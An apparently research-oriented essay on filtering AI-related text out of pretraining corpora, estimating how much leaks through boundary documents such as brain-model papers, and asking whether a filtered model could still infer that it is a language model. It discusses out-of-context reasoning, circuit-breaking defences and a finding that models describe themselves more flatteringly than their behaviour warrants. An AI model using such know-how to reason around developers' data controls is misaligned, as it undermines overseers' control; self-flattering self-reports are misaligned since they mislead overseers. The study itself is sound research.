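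Some of those words are also ambiguous, as in the brain-model papers. Xiao and colleagues use "loss" both for what their network minimises and in "loss-of-function" experiments, in which they disabled a gene. A classifier that uses context could probably separate these two senses. But Rathi and Radford's features came from a model that already represented medicine clearly, and it is less certain that any model has features that separate training a network from fitting a regression, given that people agree on what counts as AI only three times in four.

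A more serious difference is that scientific results depend on their methods, whereas biology is still mostly readable without medicine. If a filter removes the neural network from a study of cell shapes, the shapes remain but readers can't tell how they were obtained. A model trained on many such papers would presumably be worse at judging whether a measurement is reliable, or at helping a biologist repeat it.

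Castro-Torres and colleagues found that journals retract papers using AI more often than other papers in nearly every health field and in six of ten life-science fields. In dentistry, the rates were 0.92 per thousand for papers using AI and 0.44 per thousand for other papers. The reasons are unknown, but the ability to spot such papers is worth protecting, and it depends on seeing what the authors did.

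The two filters also have different goals. Medicine contains a huge number of facts, so a model that learns a few of them still performs poorly at medicine. The training recipe in a typical tracking paragraph has perhaps half a dozen parts, and the same parts appear in thousands of papers and in machine-learning tutorials. A slowdown measured across all of medicine is therefore weak evidence of how many copies of such a short recipe a filter would have to catch.

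There is little reason to filter the methods in most biology papers. The exceptions are papers that explain a design similar to that of the model being trained on the corpus. AlphaFold 2 uses attention layers, and protein language models are usually transformers that learn to predict missing or upcoming amino acids instead of words. A biologist who trains one may describe its layers, its loss and the effect of adding more weights. If labellers were asked whether a passage describes how a transformer works, as with the brain models, the filter would remove these explanations and keep descriptions of mouse-tracking software. Token filtering could then remove the description of the design and keep the sentences about which proteins the protein model got wrong.

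## How much technical text about AI gets through?

Technical text about AI can stay in a filtered corpus for two reasons. The filter may miss a document that the rule says to remove, or the rule may say to keep it. The first amount is a simple product:

missed documents = corpus size × prevalence × (1 − recall)

The number of good documents lost depends on the false-positive rate, which is the share of wanted documents that the filter flags:

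wrongly removed documents = corpus size × (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Researchers usually report precision instead of the false-positive rate. Precision changes with prevalence, so a filter's precision on one corpus is a poor guide to its precision on another. The false-positive rate is a better guide if the two corpora contain similar kinds of documents.

### One million papers

This hypothetical example applies CSET's first arXiv classifier, which had a precision of 83% and a recall of 85%, to one million scientific papers. It assumes that 3.8% of them are unwanted, which was the share of PubMed papers matching Bongrand's search for AI terms in 2023. Nobody seems to have used this classifier to filter a training corpus.

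1. Dunham and colleagues had 1,060,321 arXiv papers, of which 107,380 (about 10%) counted as AI. At a recall of 85%, the classifier would catch 91,273 of these.
2. If those are 83% of everything it flags, it also flags about 18,700 of the 952,941 other papers. The false-positive rate is therefore 1.96%.
3. The million papers include 38,000 unwanted ones. The filter removes 32,300 and misses 5,700.
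4. Of the 962,000 wanted papers, it removes 1.96%, or about 18,900.
5. Precision is 32,300 out of 51,200, or 63%.

The same classifier gives very different results as prevalence changes:

| Unwanted share of a million papers | Unwanted papers missed | Good papers removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1% (as on arXiv) | 15,200 | 17,600 | 83% |
| 3.8% | 5,700 | 18,900 | 63% |
| 1% | 1,500 | 19,400 | 30% |
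| 0.1% | 150 | 19,600 | 4% |

The number of good papers removed barely changes from row to row, because nearly all the papers in every row are good. In the last row, the filter removes 23 good papers for every unwanted one.

Both inputs are uncertain. The newer classifier that Schoeberl and colleagues tested flagged 3.7% of 72.6 million publications, but this is only weak support for the 3.8%, because some of the flagged papers are mistakes. If that classifier also had a false-positive rate of 2%, more than half of its flags would be wrong, and the true prevalence would be nearer 2%. The false-positive rate is probably lower outside arXiv, because a nursing paper is easier to tell from AI than a statistics paper is. It is probably higher in neuroscience, where CSET's classifiers for single subjects flagged 11% and 15% of papers. The 18,900 good papers would then include a disproportionate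 number about the brain.

Dunham and colleagues also trained a model for the machine-learning tag alone, but its recall was only 47%, so 20,100 of the 38,000 unwanted papers would stay. It would remove fewer good papers than the other filter, about 6,300, and its precision would be 74%. Comparing the two filters by precision would therefore favour this one, even though it would miss three and a half times as many unwanted papers. The models for robotics, computer vision and language had recalls of 73%, 81% and 86%, so machine learning, the subject most concerned with how networks learn, was the hardest of the four to recognise.

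*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) discusses elusion, a measure lawyers use when they search large collections for evidence. It is the share of relevant documents among those the search left behind. Here the equivalent is 5,700 of the 948,800 papers that remain, or 0.6%. Even a filter that removed nothing would score only 3.8%, so a low share of unwanted text in the final corpus may just mean that there was little to begin with.

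If each paper has 8,000 tokens, the 5,700 missed papers contain about 46 million tokens and the 20,100 contain about 161 million, out of 8 billion in the original collection. If the only unwanted part of each paper is a 300-token paragraph about training a network, the 5,700 papers contain just 1.7 million unwanted tokens. Anyone reporting leakage therefore needs to state whether the figure counts documents, all their tokens or only the unwanted tokens.

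Refilling a filtered corpus to its original size by repeating documents also repeats some of the papers the filter missed. Tice and colleagues drew 500 billion tokens from 453.5 billion distinct ones by repeating randomly chosen documents, so each retained token appeared about 1.1 times on average. With the same procedure, 5,700 missed papers would appear about 6,300 times in total, and roughly one in ten would appear more than once. The unwanted share of the corpus would stay the same, and the extra tenth probably matters little. But if a filter discarded half the corpus, refilling it would make each missed paper appear twice on average. A researcher could reduce the problem by repeating only documents with very low classifier scores.

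### Why boundary documents leak more

A recall of 85% is an average over easy and hard papers. Suppose that 30,000 of the 38,000 unwanted papers are plainly about machine learning and the filter catches 95% of them. To reach 85% overall, it needs to catch only 3,800 of the other 8,000, which are boundary documents. It would then miss 1,500 of the plainly machine learning papers and 4,200 of the boundary documents. Boundary documents would make up about a fifth of the unwanted papers but nearly three-quarters of those that get through.

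The split is invented, but in CSET's results recall did fall when the test papers changed. Schoeberl and colleagues' classifier found 87% of AI papers on arXiv and 81% of papers from leading AI conferences, even though many of those conference papers were in its training data. Recall for keyword search fell from 62% to 50%. The classifier missed a 2018 conference paper on optimisation in networks of computers, which uses mathematics close to that of training a model. It also missed a study of Silk Road, an online black market, which has little to do with AI. Part of the drop therefore comes from counting every paper at an AI conference as an AI paper.

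Both CSET classifiers read only titles and abstracts, so they can miss biology papers that mention AI methods only in the main text. In a million papers like the *PLOS ONE* articles that Castro-Torres and colleagues studied, 76,000 would use AI methods, but only about 21,000 would mention this in the abstract. Even a perfect classifier limited to abstracts would miss about 55,000 papers, almost ten times as many as in the example above. A researcher applying the middle or broad rule to scientific papers would gain far more from a mediocre classifier that reads the methods section than from an excellent one limited to abstracts.

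The opposite error, removing text that isn't about AI, is also likely to occur mostly near the boundary between the fields, because a neuroscience paper on a spiking network looks more like AI than a paper on soil does.

### What the rules themselves leave in

Even a perfect filter leaves technical text in the corpus if the rule permits it. Tice and colleagues meant to remove most AI discourse while preserving basic knowledge of AI, so their filter did not fail if it kept a plain explanation of machine learning. A filter meant to keep the model ignorant of its own machinery would need to remove that explanation.

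A filter can follow its rule exactly and still let text through because the rule is wrong, as an example from forecasting shows. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict events that have already happened, using a web search that hides anything dated after a cutoff. One question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The benchmark recorded 8 June as the day the answer became known, so it allowed pages dated up to and including 7 June. That cutoff was a day too late, because a report from 7 June already named the three drivers. One model found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts.

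A better classifier reduces only the text that the filter keeps by mistake. Suppose a researcher adopts the middle rule, and the million papers include 38,000 unwanted ones and another 10,000 that the rule protects, which describe artificial networks as theories of the brain. Raising recall from 85% to 95% cuts the missed papers from 5,700 to 1,900, but the total number of remaining papers with self-relevant content falls only from 15,700 to 11,900. The researcher would have to change the rule to remove the 10,000 protected papers.

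Labels can also fail to match the filter's purpose. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies tokens related to a subject, whereas an ideal filter would remove exactly the tokens that build an unwanted ability.

The table applies the three rules to the four kinds of boundary document, assuming a filter that works on passages but makes the kinds of mistake described in earlier sections. It gives no rates, because nobody seems to have measured them for these documents. "Permitted" marks text that the rule keeps, and "missed" marks text that the filter should have removed under that rule.

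| Document type | Rule | Removed | Lost by mistake | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of backpropagation | Narrow | Remarks about language models and other AI systems | Brain research that mentions "transformers" or "neural networks" | Nearly all explanations (permitted) |
| | Middle | Programming tutorials, engineering textbooks | Theories of the cortex that read like machine learning | Explanations within brain theories (permitted); asides in neuroscience articles (missed) |
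| | Broad | All accounts of how artificial networks learn | Control theory, experiments on living cells | The chain rule and control theory (permitted); accounts that never name the method (missed) |
| Perceptron history | Narrow | Predictions about thinking machines, comparisons with chatbots | Biography and psychology on the same page | How the perceptron learned (permitted) |
| | Middle | The perceptron as a computing device | The perceptron as a theory of the brain | Brain theory (permitted); engineering in 1950s vocabulary (missed) |
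| | Broad | Every description of the perceptron and its learning rule | Hebb's theory of living cells | The Rescorla–Wagner formula (permitted); papers in old vocabulary (missed) |
| Computational brain models | Narrow | Debates about whether language models think like people | Papers about "agents" or "alignment" in other senses | Almost all models, including attention in the hippocampus (permitted) |
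| | Middle | Introductions to transformers as technology, Centaur's training | Spiking models that mention "loss" and "training data" | Networks as theories (permitted); engineering details among them (missed) |
| | Broad | All artificial networks | Studies of living neural networks | Dopamine formulas (permitted); models that avoid the usual terms (missed) |
| Machine-learning methods in biology | Narrow | Almost nothing | Papers that name a transformer or an AI company | Nearly all methods (permitted) |
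| | Middle or broad | Paragraphs on tracking, cell outlines and protein prediction | Ordinary statistics, and the evidence that a measurement is reliable | Methods that the abstract doesn't mention, if the filter reads only abstracts (missed) |

Under the narrow rule, most of the technical text that remains is text the rule allows, so measuring recall more carefully would barely change the estimate of what text a model could be trained on. The filter's misses matter much more under the broad rule, especially in biology papers and older texts.

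### What happened in corpora with a cutoff date

The closest measurements from whole pretraining corpora come from historical language models, which researchers try to train only on text written before a chosen year. It should be much easier to tell whether a text was written before 1931 than whether it is about AI, although some documents are hard to classify by date too, such as an old novel with a modern introduction. So if later text gets into these corpora, some text about AI will very probably get past an AI filter.

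In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They used a classifier based on short runs of words to remove documents containing anachronisms. The finished model still contained some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal.

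Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, asked talkie, their own model and three others about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. Under a strict standard, which required the correct year and something beyond the wording of the question, no model was right about more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, the highest figure was 0.9%.

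These figures are low partly because the models could recall little of anything. On events before its cutoff, talkie scored 34.5% under the strict standard, and the best version of Luo and colleagues' model scored 6.2%. Before it was trained for conversation, talkie scored 2.9% on earlier events, and under the looser standard it recalled 0.3% of later events instead of 0.9%. The pretraining corpus was the same in both cases, so a weak score from a newly pretrained model is poor evidence that the corpus is clean.

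Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to misdated volumes, from which their model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. Their main collection of books dated journals and other serials by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as one from before 1913. A filter for AI text that relied on a journal's subject label could fail in the same way, by keeping every article in a psychology journal that had since begun to publish work on language models.

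Two other projects measured the later text in their corpora. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918 and estimated that later text from one online library of literature made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. The lower figure counts only texts that are certainly from after 1918, mostly modern translations. The upper figure includes every translation whose translator lived past 1918 and every untranslated work whose author did. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) collected Chinese books from before 1840 and found at least four that were apparently written later, which made up 0.05% of the characters.

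These figures are lower than the 0.6% in the example, but they aren't upper limits on what remained. Kocur's range covers a single source that supplies under 1% of the corpus, and Liu's 0.05% leaves out later prefaces and notes inside older books. In all four projects, the main cause of leakage was usually a wrong date or an unnoticed modern addition rather than a hard question of definition. An AI filter would face similar problems and also disagreement over what counts as AI.

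### How to check what is left

Searching the filtered corpus for the words the filter used is the easiest check, but it reveals almost nothing about what the filter missed. Kocur's filter reduced the number of documents containing "hitler" from 331 to zero, yet later text without modern vocabulary still got through. Liu likewise notes that the absence of late emperors' names showed only that the rules had run. Searching for markers that the rules did not use turned up prefaces from the 1840s and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

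For an AI filter, this would mean keeping some terms off the blocklist for the audit. If the list contained "neural network" and "backpropagation", an auditor could search for "hidden units", "association units" or "delta rule" (a name for learning from the gap between output and target). Someone would have to read the results, since many would not be about AI. When Kocur read examples of candidate terms in context, more terms failed than passed. "Stalin", for example, was a surname in the press of 1914. Such a search can prove that unwanted text remains and suggest how to improve the filter, but it can't estimate how much remains.

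A random sample of the remaining papers can show roughly how much unwanted text gets through. Suppose an auditor draws 300 of the 948,800 remaining papers at random, reads each in full and finds nothing unwanted. If the unwanted share were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The usual 95% upper limit on the unwanted share is therefore about 1%, or some 9,500 papers. The filter caught 32,300 unwanted papers, so the clean sample is compatible with a recall as low as 77%. If the filter missed 5,700 papers, as in the example, about one audit in six would find none of them.

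Lawyers traditionally sample 2,399 documents for this kind of check, which is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). That margin would be far too coarse here, since 2% of the remaining papers is 19,000, half the original number of unwanted papers. But the estimate is tighter when unwanted papers are rare. A sample of 2,399 would contain about 14 of them, which would put the total still in the corpus at roughly 2,800 to 8,600.

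Repeating an audit until it comes out clean makes the result too optimistic. If someone drew up to five samples of 300, made changes to the filter in between that had no effect, and stopped at the first clean sample, they would have a 59% chance of getting one with all 5,700 papers still in place. Lewis and colleagues show a related flaw in legal searches, where reviewers commonly check their estimated recall as they go and stop as soon as it reaches the target. With a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, true recall averages about 45% in their simplest example. An auditor can use as many samples as needed to improve a filter, but the final estimate should come from a fresh sample of a size fixed in advance.

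A simple random sample is also inefficient, because most papers are nowhere near the boundary. Stratified sampling divides the remaining papers into groups and draws a separate sample from each. The sorting can be crude, using journal names or a few keywords, because a misplaced paper still has a known chance of selection. Here is how an audit under the broad rule might turn out, with invented counts:

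| Group | Papers remaining | Papers read | Unwanted | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain models and theories of learning | 12,000 | 300 | 60 | 2,400 |
| Histories of psychology and computing | 2,800 | 300 | 15 | 140 |
| Other biology and medicine | 334,000 | 300 | 2 | 2,230 |
| Everything else | 600,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated total is about 4,770. A simple random sample of the same size would have included about 15 papers from the first group and three or four from the second, too few to learn much about either.

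Each group's result has to be scaled by that group's size. Pooling the samples would give 77 unwanted papers in 1,200, or 6.4%. That would imply about 61,000 unwanted papers in the corpus, more than it contained before filtering. Liu avoided this mistake with a sample of 150 books, 90 of them from the parts of the collection most likely to contain errors. One book was probably late and another was doubtful. Liu used these findings to improve the rules, not to estimate the error rate.

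Further reading would be better spent on the two largest groups in the table, even though the brain papers have by far the highest rate of leakage. The estimate for brain models is already fairly secure, give or take about 540 papers. But two hits in 300 biology papers could mean anything from about 300 to 8,000 in the whole group, and the last group could contain up to 6,000 even though its sample had none.

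A language model can do much of this reading. Ma and colleagues had GPT 6.1 Sol check 10,000 search results that had passed their date filter, and it labelled 137 (1.37%) as leaks. People then confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that the model had not labelled. By the same reasoning as for the 300 papers, the results that people didn't check could contain up to about 30 more leaks, which would raise the rate to about 1.7%. The audit counted only statements of fact about events after the cutoff, but the filter was supposed to remove schedules and speculation too, so the rate by the filter's standard might have been higher.

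An AI audit could cover both standards by recording whether the rule requires removing each passage and whether the passage describes machinery or training like the model's own. The first answer measures the filter's mistakes, and the second measures how much technical text remains for any reason. Auditors should also read a sample of the removed text, because they can't tell from the remaining corpus how many good papers are gone. Ma and colleagues' filter, for instance, discarded a page from September 2025 because it treated that date as later than April 2026.

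Testing the finished model can't replace reading its training text. Liu measured the model's surprisal on accounts of events in Chinese history, relative to a modern model's. The ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for those up to 1820, while for modern models without a cutoff it hardly changed. The model behaved much as if the cutoff had worked, and none of Liu's tests revealed the late books and notes that the audit had found in its training data.

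## Can a model learn what it is from the text that gets through?

A model that can explain backpropagation perfectly might still take itself for a person. To work out what it is from the text left in a filtered corpus, it would have to learn three things:

1. Artificial neural networks learn by adjusting their weights to reduce an error.
2. Machines built this way can produce language.
3. It is one of those machines.

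The third step is self-location, and general knowledge doesn't guarantee it. In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised he was that shopper. Until then he knew that somebody was making a mess, but not that it was him.

Even a model that takes this step could mean several things by "I". *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) experiments with five of these meanings, including the model's file of weights and the whole family of models it belongs to. For a filter, it is enough to ask whether the model recognises that it is a language model at all.

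The three rules leave different amounts of text for each step:

| Step | Narrow rule leaves | Middle rule leaves | Broad rule leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| How networks learn | Nearly all explanations | Explanations within theories of the brain | Gradient descent and the chain rule, without networks |
| Such machines produce language | Elman's next-word network, parts of papers comparing language models with brains | Much the same | Only what the filter misses |
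| "I am one of them" | Only what the filter misses | Only what the filter misses | Only what the filter misses |

### Learning from stray passages

OpenAI tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training data of GPT-2, its 2019 model, but about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40-gigabyte corpus. GPT-2 could still translate French into English, though badly. It scored 11.5 out of 100, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5.

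More recent work also suggests that a small leak can teach a good deal. Rathi and Radford conclude from their medical filters that models learn effectively from short runs of tokens inside longer documents. Marosi and Antal give a formula for how much of a skill returns if a share f of the relevant examples stays in training:

odds with a leak = f × (odds with all the examples) + (1 − f) × (odds with none)

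The formula compares models that are equally good at predicting everything else. Suppose a model trained on all the examples is right 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), and a model trained on none of them is right half the time (odds of 1 to 1). If 15% of the examples leak through, the odds are 0.15 × 9 + 0.85 × 1 = 2.2, so the model is right 69% of the time, which restores nearly half of the lost accuracy. The formula worked well for getting out of check in chess and for naming the capitals of countries, but was less accurate for several other skills.

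*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) has a more encouraging result for people who build filters. Cohen and colleagues replaced names in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". Their software missed 10–13% of the names, yet the models still did little better than chance on factual questions when they had no text to consult. They suspect that most of the missed names were rare ones, which carry few of the facts that people ask about. Misses would probably matter more for a filter for AI text, because the documents it is most likely to miss include papers that explain a network in full.

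*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measures a leak by how much unwanted text an ordinary model would need to learn the same amount. By this measure, a filter leaks every unwanted token it misses. The paper tests an alternative that steers unwanted knowledge into particular weights, which developers can then delete. With this method, a small model learned only as much from 144 million missed tokens as it normally would from 965,000. The paper also warns that larger models may need more accurate classifiers, because the number of bad documents needed to influence a model seems to stay roughly constant as models grow.

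### Putting separate facts together

A model can learn French from French text more easily than it can conclude from a psychology textbook that talking machines exist. Reaching that conclusion requires combining facts from different documents, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment by Lukas Berglund and colleagues. They trained a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that answers in German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. This worked only if the training text stated the facts in many different ways.

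In one test from 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. No single distance was enough to identify the city, but after training, the model could identify it as Paris. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tested something closer to self-knowledge. They trained models to choose risky options and found that the models then described themselves as risk-taking.

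The experiment closest to self-location is in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025). The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin answered in German, Albatross gave wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words beginning with vowels. The training text described these habits but included no examples of them. The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of the habits, and asked the model its name.

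GPT-4o often identified itself as Pangolin after German replies, but it mostly failed with the other two chatbots. After a run of vowel words, it became less likely to call itself Axolotl. It was better at describing how it had been behaving than at naming the chatbot that behaved that way.

This shows that a model can match a description from its training to its own behaviour, at least when the clue is as obvious as a change of language. GPT-4o also had a lot of help, because the descriptions were about chatbots, developers had already trained it as an AI assistant, and the researchers asked it who it was. A neuroscience paper provides none of this help, and it describes a learning process that leaves no obvious mark on a model's replies.

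### What "I" means in a corpus

Šekrst tested whether models that have read about AI start to speak as an AI, using two families of small models. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a corpus assembled before chatbot transcripts were common, while OLMo 2 was trained on newer text that included some of them. Šekrst used 40 test items to collect about 90,000 continuations from 66 points in the two families' pretraining and from later stages of OLMo 2. Some items put a question such as "Are you conscious?" directly to the model, and others put it to a chatbot in a story.

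| | Pythia, 410 million weights | OLMo 2, 1 billion weights, end of pretraining | OLMo 2, finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of "as an AI language model" per billion tokens of training text | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 in the example dialogues |
| Continuations that speak as an AI, per 100 that mention one | 0.8 | 5.8 | 195 |

Only 62 of Pythia's 42,500 continuations contained a first-person statement as an AI, and Šekrst judged all of them accidental. OLMo 2 produced 765 such statements during pretraining, but 74% of them came in response to prompts for a story about a chatbot. It had learned to write AI characters without identifying itself as an AI.

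The rate at which OLMo 2 spoke as an AI levelled off early and stayed low for the rest of four trillion training tokens, although Šekrst had expected the newer text to make this the default and the model improved in other ways. Training on a further 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues then changed this. The finished assistant was still inconsistent, and when asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts.

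The Pile contains a large collection of arXiv papers, so Pythia had plenty of opportunity to learn how neural networks work, but it didn't apply any of this to itself. Models this small are poor at drawing inferences of any kind, so the result is weak evidence of what a much larger model would do.

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) compared eight somewhat larger pretrained models, with up to 9 billion weights, to their assistant versions, using prompts that invited them to talk about themselves. The pretrained models gave disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" in 12% of replies. The assistant versions did so in 53%, but in only 36% without the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. The 12% may not show that the pretrained models worked out what they were from web text alone, because one of the prompts asked the model to describe what was happening "computationally"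 as it generated its response, which gives away much of the answer.

Talkie was trained on text from before 1931, which contains almost nothing about AI. ArisC reports in a forum post, *ArisC's Shortform*, that the model's replies described it as a man and included supposed memories of childhood. In another post, *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, its reply was that it was born in Virginia in 1856 and educated at Princeton, as Woodrow Wilson was. The question in that title comes close to requesting a human answer, and neither post is a controlled test, but the replies fit Šekrst's view that the context fills in the "I". They don't show how a model would describe itself if its training text covered neural networks but not AI.

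### Models describe AI assistants in general

Current assistants do say that they are AIs. To test how much they know about themselves, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what the models did. They ran nine sets of behavioural tests on nine models from six laboratories, testing three of the models both with and without extra reasoning. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, and whether the model could predict which subjects this would happen in most.

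The figures are average correlations between predicted and actual behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
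| The other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's account of itself was no better than its account of AI agents in general, and worse than other models' accounts of themselves. The most advanced models were not clearly better. Asking a model about "you" instead of a generic agent mainly made its answer more flattering. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's.

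Blandfort and Pawar think that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about AI. If so, filtering out that text would remove much of the material models use to describe themselves. Blandfort and Pawar didn't test this by training a model without it, and example dialogues could supply the same picture later.

Their result is less reassuring about technical self-knowledge than it may seem. Models differ in how readily they give in to users, so a generic account is a poor guide to whether a particular model will. But nearly all language models use attention layers, predict tokens and learn by backpropagation, so a generic account of how they work is mostly correct for whichever model gives it.

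### Giving a filtered model a paper

A filter controls what a model learns in training, but a user can still paste a paper into the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts about risky biology. The researchers had Claude write them so that an expert could answer from memory but a non-expert would need the abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

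The models became much worse at using the abstracts when the researchers combined the filter with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. That protection failed when the researchers first trained the models further on the removed subject and then supplied the abstract. Circuit breaking would also be a poor fit for an assistant that neuroscientists use, because it would interfere with the assistant's ability to read their papers.

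Cohen and colleagues found that missing knowledge can even improve reading. They trained two versions of a model with 1.7 billion weights on 20 billion tokens of text, then trained both further on questions about supplied passages. The version trained without names answered 56.7% of these questions correctly, compared with 49.8% for the ordinary version. Models have more difficulty with less familiar material. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python programs and asked for new ones. The models managed only one-line programs and small edits, such as changing a plus to a minus to turn an encoding function into a decoding one.

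A reasonably capable filtered model given Whittington and colleagues' paper on the hippocampus could therefore probably answer questions about how attention works. The paper's introduction to transformers would also help with the second step. Whether the model would conclude that the paper describes its own architecture is a separate question, with no equivalent in the biology test. A prompt that began "You are a transformer" would settle that question immediately.

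### The argument that brain science is enough

Someone who doubts that filtering can keep a model ignorant of itself might argue as follows:

1. The remaining text explains how artificial networks learn.
2. Some of it states or implies that such networks can produce language.
3. A capable model can combine facts from separate documents.
4. It can tell from its own situation that the combined description fits it.
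5. It can therefore work out what it is.

The first premise is true under the narrow and middle rules. Under the broad rule, the model would have to rely on documents the filter missed to learn what it is, or work out the idea of a trained network from calculus and the study of living brains.

The second depends on which papers get through the filter. Many psychologists read about Elman's small next-word network in the 1990s without expecting a machine that could hold a conversation. Someone reading a comparison of GPT2-XL with brain scans doesn't need that foresight, because the paper describes a working language model.

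The experiments behind the third premise repeated a fact in hundreds of wordings or gave many clues to a single answer. Facts about networks in a filtered corpus would be more scattered. But newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so they could recall separate facts and connect them as they write. I expect this to make such inferences easier, and the premise will probably become safer to assume as models improve.

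The fourth premise is the weakest. A reader can tell from a reply that it is in German, but not whether its writer learned by backpropagation. A model might detect that it has no eyes or hands, but Talkie has neither and still generated a claim to have had a childhood.

### The argument that nothing connects the description to the reader

The opposite argument grants that technical text will remain and denies that it matters:

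1. In text written by people, "I" nearly always means a person.
2. Scientific papers describe artificial networks from the outside.
3. Without AI discourse, the corpus contains no machine that speaks for itself.
4. Nothing later in training or use tells the model that it is a machine.
5. It therefore has no reason to apply the descriptions to itself.

Šekrst's results support the first two premises, though only for small models. The third requires a filter that misses nothing and a broad definition of AI. The narrow rule would presumably keep *Pinocchio*, whose hero is a talking puppet made by a carpenter.

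The fourth premise is false for almost every assistant in use, because developers train their models to say they are AIs. A developer could leave this out of the example dialogues, but a user could still tell the model what it is, and the open-book test suggests the model could use that information.

The second argument describes pretraining better, but its fourth premise fails as soon as anyone tells the model what it is. Telling the model this also supplies what the first argument was missing, because a model that already knows how language models work then knows a good deal about itself without having to infer it from its own behaviour.

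The second step therefore matters most for a filter. Suppose a developer tells a model that it is a language model, but its training corpus described backpropagation only as a theory of how the cortex learns. The model would still have to guess that language models learn in the same way. A single paper comparing a language model with the brain could make that connection. The filter suggested earlier for brain models, which removes only descriptions of transformers and large language models, would address this.

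### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested either argument by filtering text about AI. A suitable experiment would use seven models that differ only in their training text: one unfiltered model, one model filtered under each of the three rules, and a control for each filtered model.

Each control would lose as many tokens as its filtered partner, taken from text unrelated to AI, networks or the brain. The removed text should match in source and document length. If the broad rule removes many scientific papers, for example, its control should also lose papers, on subjects such as geology. Otherwise, a drop in brain-science scores could come from having less scientific writing in general. All seven models should train on the same number of tokens, and the six reduced corpora should repeat the same amount of text to make up for what was removed.

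Labelling each passage once, with the three questions suggested earlier, would allow the researchers to build every corpus from the same labels. Since each broader rule adds to what the narrower one removes, each comparison would isolate one kind of text:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Filtered model and its control | The effect of the subject, apart from the loss of text |
| Narrow and middle | The effect of machine-learning explanations and methods |
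| Middle and broad | The effect of artificial networks as theories of the brain |

*DETER* points out that filtering out more text removes more of the wanted knowledge along with the unwanted, so repeating the broad rule at a second threshold would help.

The first test would cover backpropagation. It should include the two-unit calculation with new numbers, worded in the terms of machine learning, neuroscience and control theory, to show whether a model has learned the method or only its name. Models can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. In the biology test used in *Deep Ignorance*, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The unfiltered model must score clearly above chance,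 because otherwise it has shown no knowledge that a filter could remove.

The second test would measure how much the filter harms a model's knowledge of brain science. It should separate questions about living tissue, such as what dopamine cells do when expected juice doesn't arrive, from questions about theories that use artificial networks. The broad-rule model should do badly on the theory questions. If it also did worse than its control on the living-tissue questions, the filter would have damaged knowledge it was supposed to keep.

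The third test would ask the models about themselves at three points:

1. **After pretraining**, using direct questions and stories, as Šekrst did. The questions must not mention computation or AI.
2. **After training on neutral dialogues** that never say what the assistant is. Levine and colleagues made theirs from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They also used Claude to judge replies, and a smaller version of talkie came out of this stage answering in lists, so a modern judge can reintroduce modern habits.
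3. **After one added sentence**, "You are a language model", in the prompt.

At each point, the researchers would ask the model how it learned to write and have it choose between descriptions of a person, a program with handwritten rules and a network with adjustable weights. They should ask these questions with and without the chat template. They should also ask how a typical language model learns, since Blandfort and Pawar's results show how easily general knowledge can be mistaken for self-knowledge.

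If text about brain science is enough for a model to learn what it is, the middle-rule model should choose the network more often than the broad-rule model even before a sentence is added telling it what it is. If nothing connects what that text describes to the model, the two models should differ only after that sentence is added. A final round could repeat the questions with a paper about transformers in the prompt, to measure how much of the difference a single document removes.

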